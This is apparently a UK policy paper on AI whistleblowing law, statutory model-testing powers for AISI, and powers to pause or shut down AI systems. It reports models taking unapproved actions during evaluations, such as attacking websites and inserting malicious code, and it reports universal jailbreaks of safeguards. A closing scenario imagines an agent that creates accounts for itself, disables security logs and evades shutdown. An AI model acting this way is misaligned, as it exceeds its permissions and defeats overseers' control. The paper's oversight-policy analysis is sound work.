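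Suppose an engineer in London learns that her employer has cut the safety testing of a new model from eight weeks to one. She thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the model will help someone carry out a deadly attack. No British law requires the tests, so she can't point to a crime or a breach of duty. Her best argument is danger to health or safety, but the Act covers only danger that has happened, is happening or is "likely". An appeal tribunal read "likely" as more probable than not in *Kraus v Penson* (2004), which concerned a breach of legal duty. The engineer's lawyer could reply that a 5 per cent chance of mass deaths already puts people in danger. A tribunal might well agree, but she would have to risk her career before she knew whether it would.

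Other dangers are harder to fit into the list of wrongdoing that whistleblowing law covers. If an AI agent breaks into another company's network during a test, that may not be a crime, because the Computer Misuse Act requires a person who intends the access. It may not put anyone's health at risk either. But whistleblowing law covers wrongdoing in any country and under any country's law, so a worker in London who reports that her employer has broken California's frontier AI law could qualify for protection.

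Ministers are already reconsidering the list. Withers' *The UK Government Consults On Potential Changes To Whistleblowing Law* (2026) reports that the government is consulting on whether the existing categories cover AI risks to public safety, national security and critical infrastructure, and whether the "substantially true" test deters people from going to prescribed persons. That consultation is the first place to send a proposal on this subject. It also makes reform more likely even without a campaign, so the 10 per cent baseline given above for the whistleblowing order may be too low.

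### An order or an amendment

Ministers have updated the list of prescribed persons by order under section 43F of the Act nearly every year since 2014. They made the latest order on 28 April 2026, laid it before Parliament on 1 May and brought it into force on 2 June, according to UK Parliament's *Public Interest Disclosure (Prescribed Persons) (Amendment) Order 2026* (2026). The order added the Security Industry Authority, which licenses security guards and had asked to be added, as its statement *SIA begins process of gaining PIDA prescribed person status* (2026) explains.

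Several bodies can already receive reports about AI in their own fields. A worker can tell the Information Commissioner about misuse of personal data, or the Financial Conduct Authority about a bank's faulty trading system. No body appears to have a remit for the dangers of frontier models in general, but a proposer should check the latest list of these bodies, since it changes often.

AISI is the obvious candidate, but there are two difficulties, the first of which is legal. Bodies on the list have usually had an "authoritative or oversight relationship" with their sector, according to the government's older *Whistleblowing prescribed persons guidance*, but AISI is not a regulator. It is also part of the Cabinet Office rather than a separate legal body. The order could instead name the Minister for the Cabinet Office and leave AISI to handle the reports. *The Public Interest Disclosure (Prescribed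 Persons) (Amendment) Order 2025* did something similar for sanctions, naming the Treasury and extending the entries for two secretaries of state. Ministers do not have to publish annual figures on the reports they receive, so the proposal should ask for a promise to publish them.

The second difficulty is that AISI depends on developers' goodwill. A company may show AISI less if its staff can also take complaints about the company there. A separate team with its own records would help, but it might not reassure everyone. If ministers create the regulator that the business committee wants, that regulator would be better placed to handle these complaints.

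An order also changes only who can receive a report. It would give the engineer someone to report to, but Parliament would have to amend the Act to settle whether her concern counts.

| | Order naming a body | Amendment adding a category |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | Where workers can safely report | What they can safely report |
| Who decides | The business secretary, unless either House objects | Both Houses, in a suitable bill |
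| Time | About five weeks once the minister signs, plus some months of preparation | About 18 months for sexual harassment, from bill to effect |
| Main weakness | Lawful but dangerous conduct may still not count | Reports to AISI still need an order |

The addition of sexual harassment to the whistleblowing categories is a useful precedent. Ministers accepted in *Strengthening protections for whistleblowers*, a factsheet on the bill, that the existing categories might already cover it. They added it anyway so that workers would no longer have to identify a crime, a breached duty or a safety risk. The same argument applies to AI. But, as Mondaq's *Whistleblowing protections for sexual harassment from 6 April 2026* notes, the drafters were able to use the definition of sexual harassment in the Equality Act 2010, and there is no equivalent definition of a dangerous AI model.

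The order is the better first step because it is quicker and would show how many people come forward. The amendment would do more good, so it makes sense to draft it now and put it to the consultation at the same time.

### Costs, and the limits for staff abroad

The official costing of earlier orders was very short. The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Public Interest Disclosure (Prescribed Persons) (Amendment) Order 2022* (2022) predicted no significant cost to business and a public cost limited to handling extra reports. The department held informal talks with the bodies concerned but no formal consultation. But many of those bodies already dealt with complaints, whereas AISI would start almost from nothing.

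This rough estimate assumes 40 reports a year, ten of which need investigation. Two case officers, a technical specialist and a lawyer, at £100,000 each including overheads, would cost £400,000 a year. A secure reporting system might cost £150,000 in the first year and £50,000 a year afterwards. Training and outside advice might cost another £50,000 a year. The total would be £600,000 in the first year and £500,000 in each later year, or under 1 per cent of AISI's budget. If reports doubled, AISI would probably need two more staff.

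If 20 employers each spend £3,000 on updating their policies, and the order and amendment together lead to five more tribunal claims a year at £30,000 each, the cost to business would be £210,000 in the first year. The true cost would have to be nearly 50 times this estimate to reach the £10 million threshold.

The Act covers wrongdoing abroad but does little for people who work abroad, such as those building frontier models in California. In *Lawson v Serco* (2006), the House of Lords held that British protection against unfair dismissal normally covers people working in Great Britain, with exceptions for some people elsewhere whose jobs have strong links to Britain. An engineer in San Francisco could report to AISI, but probably couldn't go to a British tribunal if her employer then sacked her. California's own law might not help her either, because it protects certain staff who report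 to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or people within the company, but not those who report to a foreign government.

Even in Britain, the Act does not protect someone who commits an offence by making the disclosure, which could exclude staff who reveal official secrets learned through defence work. Some outside testers may also fall outside its definition of a worker. The *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026), by the campaign group AIWI, recommends covering evaluation organisations as well as developers. Ministers could do this without a new Act, because they can already widen the definition of a worker by order.

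### The same proposal at three lengths

Ministers, special advisers and sympathetic MPs will read one page. It should open with the decision and leave out the history of AI.

> **Protecting AI staff who report serious dangers**
>
> The business secretary should use next year's order on whistleblowing bodies to name the Minister for the Cabinet Office as someone to whom workers can report serious dangers from AI models. AISI would handle the reports. The order should be in force by 30 June 2027. Former employees of leading AI companies have told MPs that contracts and financial pressures discourage staff from raising concerns. Staff in Britain also have no obvious official body to go to, so ministers may learn of a danger only after it has caused harm. Section 43F of the Employment Rights Act 1996 already provides the power to make the change, which would cost about £600,000 in the first year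 and £500,000 a year after that, with little cost to business. Developers may become more guarded with AISI, so a separate team should handle the reports. The order would not protect most staff abroad. It would also not cover every danger that breaks no law, though a later amendment could address this. Officials in the Cabinet Office and the business department should agree the wording by 28 February.

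The official in charge of whistleblowing law will read the longer paper, along with lawyers, economists and whoever controls the budget. Six to ten pages is enough. Most will turn straight to the part that concerns them, so each heading should make sense on its own.

| Heading | What the paper would say |
|---|---|
| Problem and evidence | Testimony to MPs; examples of dangers that staff could report; what nobody yet knows, such as how many people have kept quiet |
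| Options | Do nothing; a voluntary promise by developers; the order; the order followed by an amendment |
| Power | Section 43F for the order; a new Act for the amendment |
| Coverage and definitions | Workers at any employer, defined by the danger they report |
| Enforcement | The worker brings a tribunal claim; AISI gains no power to investigate or fine |
| Cost and staffing | Four posts; £1.6 million over three years; assumptions shown line by line |
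| Nations | England, Scotland and Wales; Northern Ireland would need its own order |
| Rights and trade | Protects freedom of expression; confidentiality rules for trade secrets; treats British and foreign employers alike |
| Review | June 2029, using the number of reports, the action taken and any fall in developers' cooperation |

Departmental lawyers read the draft wording. If it is going into a bill, so do parliamentary counsel, the government's specialist drafters, who will almost certainly rewrite it. The draft is still useful because it forces the proposer to settle what the words mean. For the order, the operative words might be:

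> In the Schedule to the Public Interest Disclosure (Prescribed Persons) Order 2014, at the appropriate place, insert "The Minister for the Cabinet Office" in the first column and "Serious dangers to the public from the development, testing, security or use of general-purpose AI models." in the second column.

For the amendment:

> (1) In section 43B(1) of the Employment Rights Act 1996, before paragraph (f), insert as a new paragraph: "that the development, testing, security or use of a general-purpose AI model has created, is creating or may create a serious danger to the public, whether or not anyone has broken the law,".
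>
> (2) In that section, insert as a new subsection: "A 'general-purpose AI model' is one that can perform a wide range of distinct tasks. A 'serious danger to the public' is a real risk of multiple deaths, of serious disruption to essential services, or of the people responsible for a model becoming unable to direct, limit or stop it."

"May create" and "real risk" are meant to cover an engineer who puts the chance of an attack at 5 per cent. The proposed wording comes before paragraph (f) because that paragraph protects reports of a cover-up only when the matter being covered up is listed before it. The words about breaking the law follow an American approach. LawAI, a legal research group, cites wording that protects reports of a substantial risk to public safety even if the developer has broken no law.

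Under the "may create" wording, a worker would still have to disclose information and hold a reasonable belief about what it shows. That is the reply to employers, who will object that the wording would protect anyone with a gloomy view of AI. AIWI suggests asking whether a reasonable person with similar expertise would believe the same. An engineer with worrying results would have a good case under that test, but a colleague who had only read an alarming article would not. A stricter alternative is "substantial and specific danger", a phrase Cleary Gottlieb quotes from a proposed American law. It would reassure employers, but might exclude someone who knows that a model is escaping its controls but can't yet say what harm will follow.

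### Why officials set proposals aside

Undefined terms are the most common fault in proposals and often the easiest to fix. If a paper proposes protecting "AI insiders", a lawyer can't tell whether that includes a contractor who labels data, a cleaner or a former employee, and the proposer may not have decided.

A proposal tends to stall when it doesn't name a responsible department. The business department is responsible for whistleblowing law and the Cabinet Office for AISI, so a paper addressed to "the government" gives each a reason to wait for the other. One sentence can name both and say which one signs the order.

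A rough cost estimate with visible assumptions is much better than none, because an official can correct the assumed salary or number of cases without starting again. If a proposal leaves out the cost, officials will assume that the proposer hasn't thought about it, and the Treasury will make its own estimate, probably a higher one.

A campaign for "a new Act to let AI workers report to a public body" would ask for a power that ministers already have, because section 43F has allowed them to name such a body since the 1990s. The opposite mistake is to ask the business secretary for an order protecting reports of lawful but dangerous conduct. Even a business secretary who agreed with the proposal would have no power to make one.

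## Giving the state power to test models

A legal right for AISI to test frontier models is among the most popular proposals in British AI policy, but ministers still haven't adopted it. Labour promised a version before the 2024 election, three-quarters of people backed statutory powers for AISI in 2025, and the Commons business committee listed the lack of them as one of ten gaps in November 2026. One reason for the delay is that AISI has usually had access to new models anyway. Another is that supporters of "statutory access" want different things, from a right to ask for a model to a ban on releasing one without AISI's approval.

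### What AISI gets from voluntary agreements

AISI began as a taskforce in 2023 and became the AI Safety Institute at the time of the Bletchley summit that November. It was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, when ministers said it would concentrate on crime and national security rather than bias or free speech. *Gatekeeping the Frontier* (2026), an article from the defence think tank RUSI, treats the new name as one sign that governments are making AI a security matter, not subject to the usual expectations of debate and disclosure. This shift is a problem for a testing law, because Parliament would want to see results that ministers might prefer to keep secret.

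At Bletchley, the leading developers agreed that governments could test their next models before release, but in April 2024 Politico reported that most had not yet allowed it. By the end of that year, AISI and its American counterpart had tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before launch. The government has since signed legally non-binding memorandums with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

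The agreements can give AISI much more than early access to models. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI and Anthropic opened their models to British and American government researchers in 2025, and that the researchers found previously unknown vulnerabilities and attack techniques. Anthropic says it supplied versions ranging from unprotected to fully safeguarded, along with scores from the filters that screen users' requests. Testers can use these to work out why a safeguard failed as well as whether it did. The companies benefit too. "They actually strengthen their system with us," said Davies, an AISI computer scientist, in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

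The agreements are voluntary, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The last of these gets the least attention. Even if AISI tested every model on time and found a serious danger in one, it would have no power under them to stop the company from releasing it.

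### What the tests have found

AISI's best-known result of 2026 is from a hacking test it published in April. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had to take over a simulated company network, a 32-step task that AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model completed all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts, and no earlier model had done so. But the network had no staff defending it, so the result doesn't show that the model could break into a well-protected company.

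A second kind of test measures safeguards. AISI's staff look for a "universal jailbreak", a method that gets a model to answer a wide range of requests it should refuse. In a report of December 2025, AISI compared two models released six months apart. The later model's safeguards were much stronger, but AISI's experts still found a universal jailbreak for dangerous biological questions after more than seven hours, compared with ten minutes for the earlier model. By May, according to The Star, AISI's staff had found major safety gaps in every leading model they had tested.

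The third finding, which the testers had not set out to measure, was that OpenAI and Anthropic models took unapproved actions during evaluations, including attacks on websites and attempts to insert malicious code. AISI disclosed this in August, according to Reporter, a Greek news site. Testing can therefore cause the harm it is meant to detect. A law that gives the state a right to test models should also specify how securely the state must test them, and who pays if a test damages somebody's website.

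These results make a good case for having government testers, but a weaker one for forcing companies to submit to testing, since AISI obtained all the results with the companies' consent.

### The interruption of September 2026

The case for compulsory testing became much stronger in September. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for approved partners only and did not give it to AISI. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* says this was the first time AISI had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports a Cabinet Office spokesperson's reply that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra just the week before.

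On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico then reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep their new models from AISI until American authorities had tested them. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, a senior US official said the aim was to make American systems secure before partners saw the models. The official also claimed that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. That is hard to reconcile with AISI's early access to Astra, unless American officials had already finished testing it.

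The request had some precedent. Earlier in the year the US government had stopped Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. It then changed its position on Mythos, which Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) described in July as the latest of several reversals. In October it changed course again and restored the UK's access to new models. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*, citing The Telegraph, credits lobbying by Narayan.

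Official statements confirm only part of this. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to the business committee's chair that Anthropic had given Mythos 5.1 to nobody outside the United States. The evidence for the White House request comes from Politico's unnamed sources and a British official who confirmed it to Bloomberg. In its statement at the time, the British government neither confirmed nor denied the request, and The Indian Express notes that ministers have never said AISI lost access more widely.

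In a written statement on 12 October, Narayan confirmed the talks with Washington and said AISI was testing the latest models, but named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. The statement therefore supports Infosecurity Magazine's report that testing has resumed, but it doesn't show that AISI ever received Mythos 5.1 or the three models launched on 22 September.

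A British testing law would have made less difference here than its supporters sometimes suggest. Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so a duty to let AISI test models before their British release would not have applied. The law could have covered Opus 5.5 if Anthropic sold it in Britain. Anthropic would then have had to choose between refusing the White House and postponing the model's British launch. That would give ministers leverage, but British customers would be the first to suffer if negotiations failed.

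### The choices inside the proposal

**AISI's legal status.** AISI is part of the Cabinet Office, and ministers can rename, move or close it without asking Parliament. An Act could make it a separate body with its own budget, board and pay scales. This would protect it from a hostile minister, but it might lose some of the closeness to ministers that let its directors write to Burnham in November and be taken seriously. Compulsory access to models doesn't require making AISI a separate body. Under the National Security and Investment Act, a minister holds the power to examine a takeover and civil servants do the work. An Act could similarly let a minister demand access to a model and leave AISI to test it.

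**When the duty applies.** Testing before release lets a developer fix faults before the public uses the model, but it comes too late for dangers that arise inside the company. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were taking part in an evaluation, so a check before release would have missed them. Testing before internal use would cover such cases, but developers produce many interim versions of a model, mostly outside Britain, and AISI could not examine them all. A third option is to let AISI request access to the models it chooses to test. This works only if AISI knows that a model exists, so developers would also need a duty to notify it.

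Staffing limits this choice more than the law does. Suppose ten developers each release six models a year, and each test occupies six specialists for four weeks. That comes to 1,440 weeks of work, or about 33 people working full time. Narayan puts AISI's technical staff at just over 100, so routine testing would occupy nearly a third of them, leaving fewer for research. AISI would need more money, or the right to skip minor releases.

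**Who enforces.** AISI already understands the models, and giving it the power to enforce would avoid creating a second organisation to compete for the same few experts. But companies may tell AISI less if it also enforces the rules. Aviation deals with this problem by separating investigation from enforcement. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch finds out why an aircraft crashed without assigning blame, and the Civil Aviation Authority makes and enforces the rules. The business committee wants a similar split between AISI and the new regulator the committee proposes.

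The separation between AISI and the regulator will only work with good rules on sharing information. Companies would treat AISI as an inspector if the regulator could demand everything AISI learned, but the regulator would have to repeat AISI's tests if it could demand nothing. A sensible compromise would be for AISI to share its test results with the regulator and keep its conversations with the company's engineers confidential.

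Ministers have so far resisted creating a new regulator. In June, according to Westminster Brief, a minister told the Lords that sector-based regulators were "best placed to know" the risks in their own fields. But testing a general-purpose model before release falls outside every regulator's field.

The third gap the committee identifies is that developers' safety claims don't have to be independently verified. Private evaluators could do much of this work, and the committee hopes Britain will export such services. Private evaluators would cost the taxpayer less than a government team and could expand faster. But a company that chooses and pays its own tester can choose a more lenient one next year, and private firms can't easily use secret intelligence about weapons or hostile states.

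The cyber bill contains a possible way round the first problem. Under government amendments in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026), a minister could direct a company to appoint a "skilled person" to help it deal with a national security risk. The minister would have to approve the appointment in writing, and could rely on a list published by GCHQ. If the same arrangement applied to frontier models, the developer would pay for the testing and the government could veto the choice of tester. AISI could run the biological and military tests itself and repeat a sample of the rest.

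No tester can be sure that the model it examined is the one the company later runs. Narayan said in October that the government would explore how British hardware expertise could help outsiders verify developers' claims. In principle, records from the chips could show that a model had not changed since its test. The method is still at an early stage, so a law passed now should not depend on it.

### The amendments in the Lords

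Peers put some of these choices into legal language at the cyber bill's committee stage in the Lords in September. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed the fullest version, a new clause printed in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). It would oblige the Secretary of State to ensure that AISI has power to do three things:

- set safety standards for certain frontier AI systems
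- inspect those systems and the practices of the people who develop or deploy them
- require a company to put right a failure to meet the standards, if necessary by suspending or restricting the system

The clause leaves the hardest questions to regulations. Ministers would define a frontier system by its training compute, its capabilities or anything else they thought appropriate, and set the procedures for notice, appeal and enforcement. The powers could go to AISI "or any successor or replacement body", so a minister could give them to a separate regulator without a new Act.

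The clause's main weakness is that it is circular. AISI could use its powers only where a system's capabilities "pose a material risk" to the networks behind essential services, but it may have to inspect the system to find out whether they do. Changing "pose" to "may pose" would mostly fix this. The restriction to networks is harder to remove because amendments have to fit the subject of the bill. The clause would probably not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was no use for hacking.

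Lord Tarassenko, an Oxford engineering professor, asked for less. Mondaq links three of his amendments (12, 85 and 86) to statutory powers for AISI. His amendment to clause 8 would require digital service providers, such as cloud companies, to follow guidance from AISI as well as the data protection regulator when they rely on an AI product. This would give AISI's advice some legal force for the first time. It would not give AISI models to test, because the duty falls on the provider using the AI, not the developer. The amendment also needs redrafting because it refers to "paragraph (1) of the NIS Regulations" without saying which regulation.

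Baroness Kidron's clause goes furthest. It would require proof that AI products that count as digital services under the cyber rules cannot cross a list of "red lines", such as resisting shutdown or helping terrorists attack infrastructure. AISI would have to assess and approve each product before anyone could offer it in Britain, which would turn AISI from a tester into a licensing authority. Testing also can't supply the proof the clause requires. It can show that a model is able to break into a network, but not that it is unable to, because a model that fails to break in during a test might still succeed later with better instructions.

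Peers don't vote on amendments in Grand Committee, so these were unlikely to pass there. Their purpose was to get an answer from the minister and to prepare for later stages, when peers can vote.

### What compulsion might cost

Most opponents of a testing law accept that tests are useful but fear that compulsion would make them less informative. A law could require companies to hand over models, but it couldn't easily make their engineers explain informally why a filter keeps failing. If developers responded by sending everything through their lawyers, AISI might learn less about each model, even if it had access to more of them.

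Bank supervisors have legal powers and still hold frank conversations with banks, which know that the supervisors could use those powers if they didn't cooperate. But banks have far more to lose in Britain than an American AI laboratory does, so the comparison is only partly reassuring. The best way to protect voluntary cooperation is to make testing a reserve power, which ministers could use only after a developer had refused a reasonable request. Companies that already cooperate would then notice almost no change.

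The other objection is that firms would release their models later in Britain, or not at all. Smith makes this case with figures from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that 7 per cent of releases were delayed or withheld in the UK and 11 per cent in the EU. The study compares each US release with the same model's release, if any, in other markets. This is a sensible approach because it removes differences between models.

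A comparison of this kind can show that British users sometimes wait, but it can't on its own show why. A company may hold a product back because of data protection law, a shortage of computing power or a request from its own government. Mythos 5.1 would count as withheld from Britain on this measure, although no British rule was involved. The percentages also count a week's delay to a minor model the same as the permanent absence of a major one, and Smith gives neither the length of the delays nor the number of releases.

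The figures also don't measure the effect of a testing law, because Britain doesn't have one and the 7 per cent reflects what happens already. The EU figure is a slightly better guide to what regulation might do, and if European rules explain the whole gap, they affect about four releases in every hundred. Researchers could learn more by asking developers for their reasons and comparing releases before and after August 2025, when the EU's duties on general-purpose models began.

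Even a few delays could matter if they involved the best models. Smith's strongest example is a flaw in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 per cent of websites, found in October with the help of OpenAI's tools. British defenders who got such tools a month late would be exposed during that month to attackers who already had them. Running the testing period alongside the developer's own final checks, rather than after them, would reduce this risk.

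### From the smallest version to the largest

AISI could start by publishing which models it has tested, how long it had to test each one and which companies refused. This needs no new law, and the government has already named some of the models, including GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. A full record would embarrass companies that refuse, but it wouldn't give AISI access to a model that a company was determined to withhold.

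Access on request is the smallest version of this power that would change a developer's obligations. A minister could require any company that offers a frontier model in Britain, or has announced a date for doing so, to let AISI test it within ten working days. The company would have to notify AISI of new models, supply a version with its safeguards switched off and pay a fine if it refused. AISI could run the tests on the company's own servers, which would reduce American worries about theft. The company could still release the model whenever it liked.

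Each larger version includes the ones above it.

| Version | What it adds | Main cost or difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Access on request | A refusal becomes a breach of the law instead of a private decision | Tests may finish after release; does not reach models offered only abroad |
| Access 14 days before release | Time to fix faults before the public gets the model | Some late British launches; more testers |
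| Access before internal use | Covers dangers that arise inside the company | Many interim versions, mostly on servers in America |
| A regulator with power to order fixes | Somebody can act on a bad result | A new body, and probably a new Act |
| Approval before release | No untested frontier model on sale in Britain | AISI or the regulator must vouch for safety that tests can't prove |

The second row is probably the best value, because faults are much easier to fix before release and an open-weight release can't be undone. The fourth row is the first to deal with a developer that cooperates fully but carries on despite bad test results. It overlaps with powers to halt a release, which raise their own difficulties.

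The change in the first row may not need another bill. When Narayan announced his plans on 12 October, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, complained that they contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. A week later the government tabled its own clause. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the clause is meant to help understand AI cyber incidents and prevent them from recurring, with consultation and secondary legislation to follow. Smith thinks it is a broad power to inspect AI companies and test their systems. If she is right, ministers could use regulations to require access on request once the bill passes, at least for models that affect essential services. A proposer should ask the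 bill team which interpretation is correct before drafting anything new.

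## Powers to pause or stop dangerous AI

British ministers have no general power to stop a developer that carries on despite a dangerous test result, and emergency regulations would probably come too late. A power to act sooner could prevent more harm than almost any other change in this field, but it is also among the hardest to get, which is why it came last in the comparison of four candidates above.

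Press reports use "kill switch" loosely, confusing at least five different powers. Someone who thinks it reckless to turn off a data centre may be willing to delay a model's release by a month.

| Power | Who would have to do what | Evidence needed | Legal basis | How to challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency shutdown | A data centre operator switches off a building or part of one | An AI system has compromised an important network and poses a catastrophic risk | Regulations under a clause that peers proposed for the cyber bill | High Court |
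| Suspending a service in Britain | The developer stops serving British customers, or they stop using the service | For orders to customers, a possible risk to national security | Government amendments to the cyber bill for customers; a new power for developers | Judicial review |
| Blocking a release | The developer waits for approval before offering a model | Under Baroness Kidron's clause, proof that the model can't cross certain "red lines" | That clause, or a new Act | Judicial review, as the clause has no appeal |
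| Pausing training or internal use | The developer stops a training run, or stops its own staff using a model | A risk that the developer can't control | A new Act | The Act would need to create an appeal |
| Prohibiting superintelligence | Nobody may develop it | Proof in court that a project meets the legal definition | A new Act | A defence at trial, then a criminal appeal |

In a judicial review, a judge decides whether a minister acted lawfully, not whether the decision was right. According to UK Parliament, Lord Clement-Jones has proposed a fuller appeal against penalties under the cyber bill, in which a tribunal would reconsider the case and could substitute its own decision. But his proposal doesn't cover the original order, and a company that has just lost its British customers needs a quick hearing on the order more than on a fine.

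### The emergency shutdown clause

The most detailed of these proposals is *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (UK Parliament, 2026), which Alex Sobel put forward in the Commons with 11 other MPs: seven from Labour, two Conservatives, one from Plaid Cymru and an independent. In the debate on 16 June, Sobel pointed out that having data centres in Britain allows the government to regulate them, according to UK Parliament. The clause did not get into the bill. MPs rejected a separate clause on digital sovereignty that day by 255 votes to 77, which shows how little chance an amendment has when ministers oppose it.

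By 21 August Lord Clement-Jones and Baroness Kidron had put a revised version to the Lords. It would let ministers make regulations giving themselves the power to shut down either a data centre or an AI system that is available to many people in Britain or to essential services. The Commons version covered only systems "used or deployed by a data centre", so the revised one is more likely to cover a model running abroad.

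Before giving an order, the minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that a network the bill protects had been compromised, that an AI system had caused or contributed to the compromise, and that it posed a "catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk means a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days.

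Data centre operators and AI providers would have to install whatever equipment they needed to obey an order, keep a secure line open to the minister and hold regular exercises. Anyone who broke these rules could go to prison for up to two years.

Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*, quotes Lord Clement-Jones as saying the power would halt a "runaway system before it can compromise our critical national infrastructure". But under his clause, a minister could act only after the system had compromised a network, which would be too late. The power would also not cover a model that helped someone make a biological weapon without compromising one.

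The drafting has other faults. The clause sets no time limit on a shutdown and doesn't require the minister to try anything milder first, despite the name "last-resort powers". The peers also added prison terms to Sobel's text without correcting the cross-references, so the duty to tell a company about its right to go to the High Court now refers to the wrong subsection. Even if that were corrected, the right would apply when ministers act on a suspected offence, for instance by closing premises, but it's unclear whether it would apply to the shutdown order itself. A better version would end every order after 72 hours unless a judge extended it, and would require the minister to choose the least disruptive order likely to work.

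The government rejected the proposal in September. The Cabinet Office said Britain "cannot simply turn AI off", though officials were still considering whether narrower measures might be needed, according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026). That is a reasonable objection to a British ban on AI development, but not to letting ministers stop a system that is damaging British networks.

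### Blocking a release or pausing training

Baroness Kidron's clause, described above, would require AISI's approval for certain AI products to be offered in Britain. It gives AISI no deadline, so AISI could block a product just by being slow.

The Commons business committee wants a regulator with broader powers. SCL reports that the regulator could delay or prohibit a release, suspend a service, and pause high-risk training and testing. A developer would need a new assessment after any material change in a system's capabilities, safeguards or use. The committee also wants everyone to know who sets the limits, what evidence they are based on, and what right there is to challenge them, and a bill would have to settle all of this.

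The evidence is hardest to specify for training, because the finished model doesn't exist yet. But developers test interim versions as they go, and a regulator might reasonably order a pause if one had twice got out of its test network and the developer couldn't explain how. Internal use is easier to judge, since the model is already working, but the regulator may never hear about a problem unless the developer has to report it or a staff member comes forward.

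A mistaken order would be expensive. If a training run uses 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each, a 14-day pause leaves $67 million worth of computing idle, unless the developer can find other work for the chips. The developer should therefore be able to get a hearing within days, and the Act should say whether it can claim compensation.

### Prohibiting superintelligence

Sobel's AI Security Bill would "effectively halt the development of superintelligent AI", according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*, which cites the BBC. The bill's supporters include ControlAI, whose own draft bill leaves the warning signs of superintelligence to be specified in regulations.

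ControlAI also worked with Sobel on his shutdown clause. Its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* exaggerates when it claims that the clause defines superintelligence as systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability", and that this could be the first definition of it in law. Those words describe a class of systems "including" superintelligent ones, and they appear only in a list of subjects for a six-monthly report to Parliament, so they would not prohibit anything.

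They would also make a poor basis for a ban. A system would have to meet all three conditions to be banned, so one that could escape its developers and attack a power grid might still be legal if it didn't upset international stability. And a court could hardly be sure that a system met the conditions until it was too late to stop it being built. A workable ban would have to cover an earlier step, such as training above a fixed amount of computing power or letting an AI system design its successor without human approval.

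In 2001 Parliament banned human reproductive cloning before anyone had done it, passing the Act in about two weeks. That Act prohibited one physical procedure, placing in a woman an embryo that had not been created by fertilisation. Building superintelligence, by contrast, would probably involve thousands of ordinary research decisions, most of them harmless on their own.

The AI minister, Narayan, thinks a ban on superintelligence is unnecessary. Breese reports that he told Labour's conference Britain had in effect already banned it. He cited his claim about copyright law, discussed above, and the country's lack of the energy and data centres to build superintelligence.

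John Buyers, the lawyer who called the copyright claim an overstatement, said Narayan was really describing how difficult and expensive it is to buy rights to so much material. A developer can lawfully train on material it owns or has licensed. If it uses anything else, the owners can sue for money, which a rich company can pay, but copyright law gives the state almost no way to stop a dangerous project.

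A shortage of electricity isn't a ban either, and the government is trying to end the shortage. Narayan's responsibilities include AI Growth Zones, which exist to get data centres built faster.

### One day with a model hosted abroad

Suppose an American developer runs an AI agent on servers in Oregon. The agent's 600 British customers, including 30 hospital trusts and water companies, let it manage their computer accounts. One night it begins creating extra accounts for itself and switching off security logs. This hypothetical assumes that Parliament has passed the cyber bill with both the government's September amendments and the peers' shutdown clause.

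At 06:00, a water company notices the new accounts and cancels the agent's permissions. This stops the agent on the company's systems within minutes and requires no legal power. The company tells the National Cyber Security Centre.

At 08:30, the centre finds the same pattern at two hospitals and wants to warn every customer, but only the developer has the full list. A power to demand that list would be more useful at this point than a power to shut anything down.

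At **09:00**, AISI phones the developer, whose local time is 1 a.m. The developer could end most of the danger by suspending the agent worldwide. In this scenario, it refuses because most customers have reported no trouble.

At 11:00, a minister directs the 30 hospital trusts and water companies to stop using the agent. The amendments published by UK Parliament allow this if a supplier's service could create a risk to national security and the order is necessary and proportionate. The supplier's location doesn't matter, since the order goes to the customer. Ministers must first list these customers in regulations, which they can do immediately in an emergency. Emergency regulations lapse after 28 days unless both Houses approve them.

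**13:00.** The other 570 customers are mostly shops, accountants and small manufacturers. The minister can only advise them to stop using the agent, so he orders the developer to suspend it throughout Britain. The developer will probably obey by the evening if it has a London office and British revenue, but it may not reply if it has neither.

At **15:00**, officials ask internet providers to block the agent's addresses. This only partly works, because some customers reach the agent through a large cloud company, at addresses shared with thousands of unrelated services.

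**At 17:00,** someone suggests shutting down the British data centres that host the customers' systems. The agent would keep running in Oregon. Some customers' systems would switch automatically to backups in Ireland, and the agent could follow them there using the accounts it has created. The shutdown might also cut off access to hospital records, payroll systems and the tools security staff are using to trace the agent.

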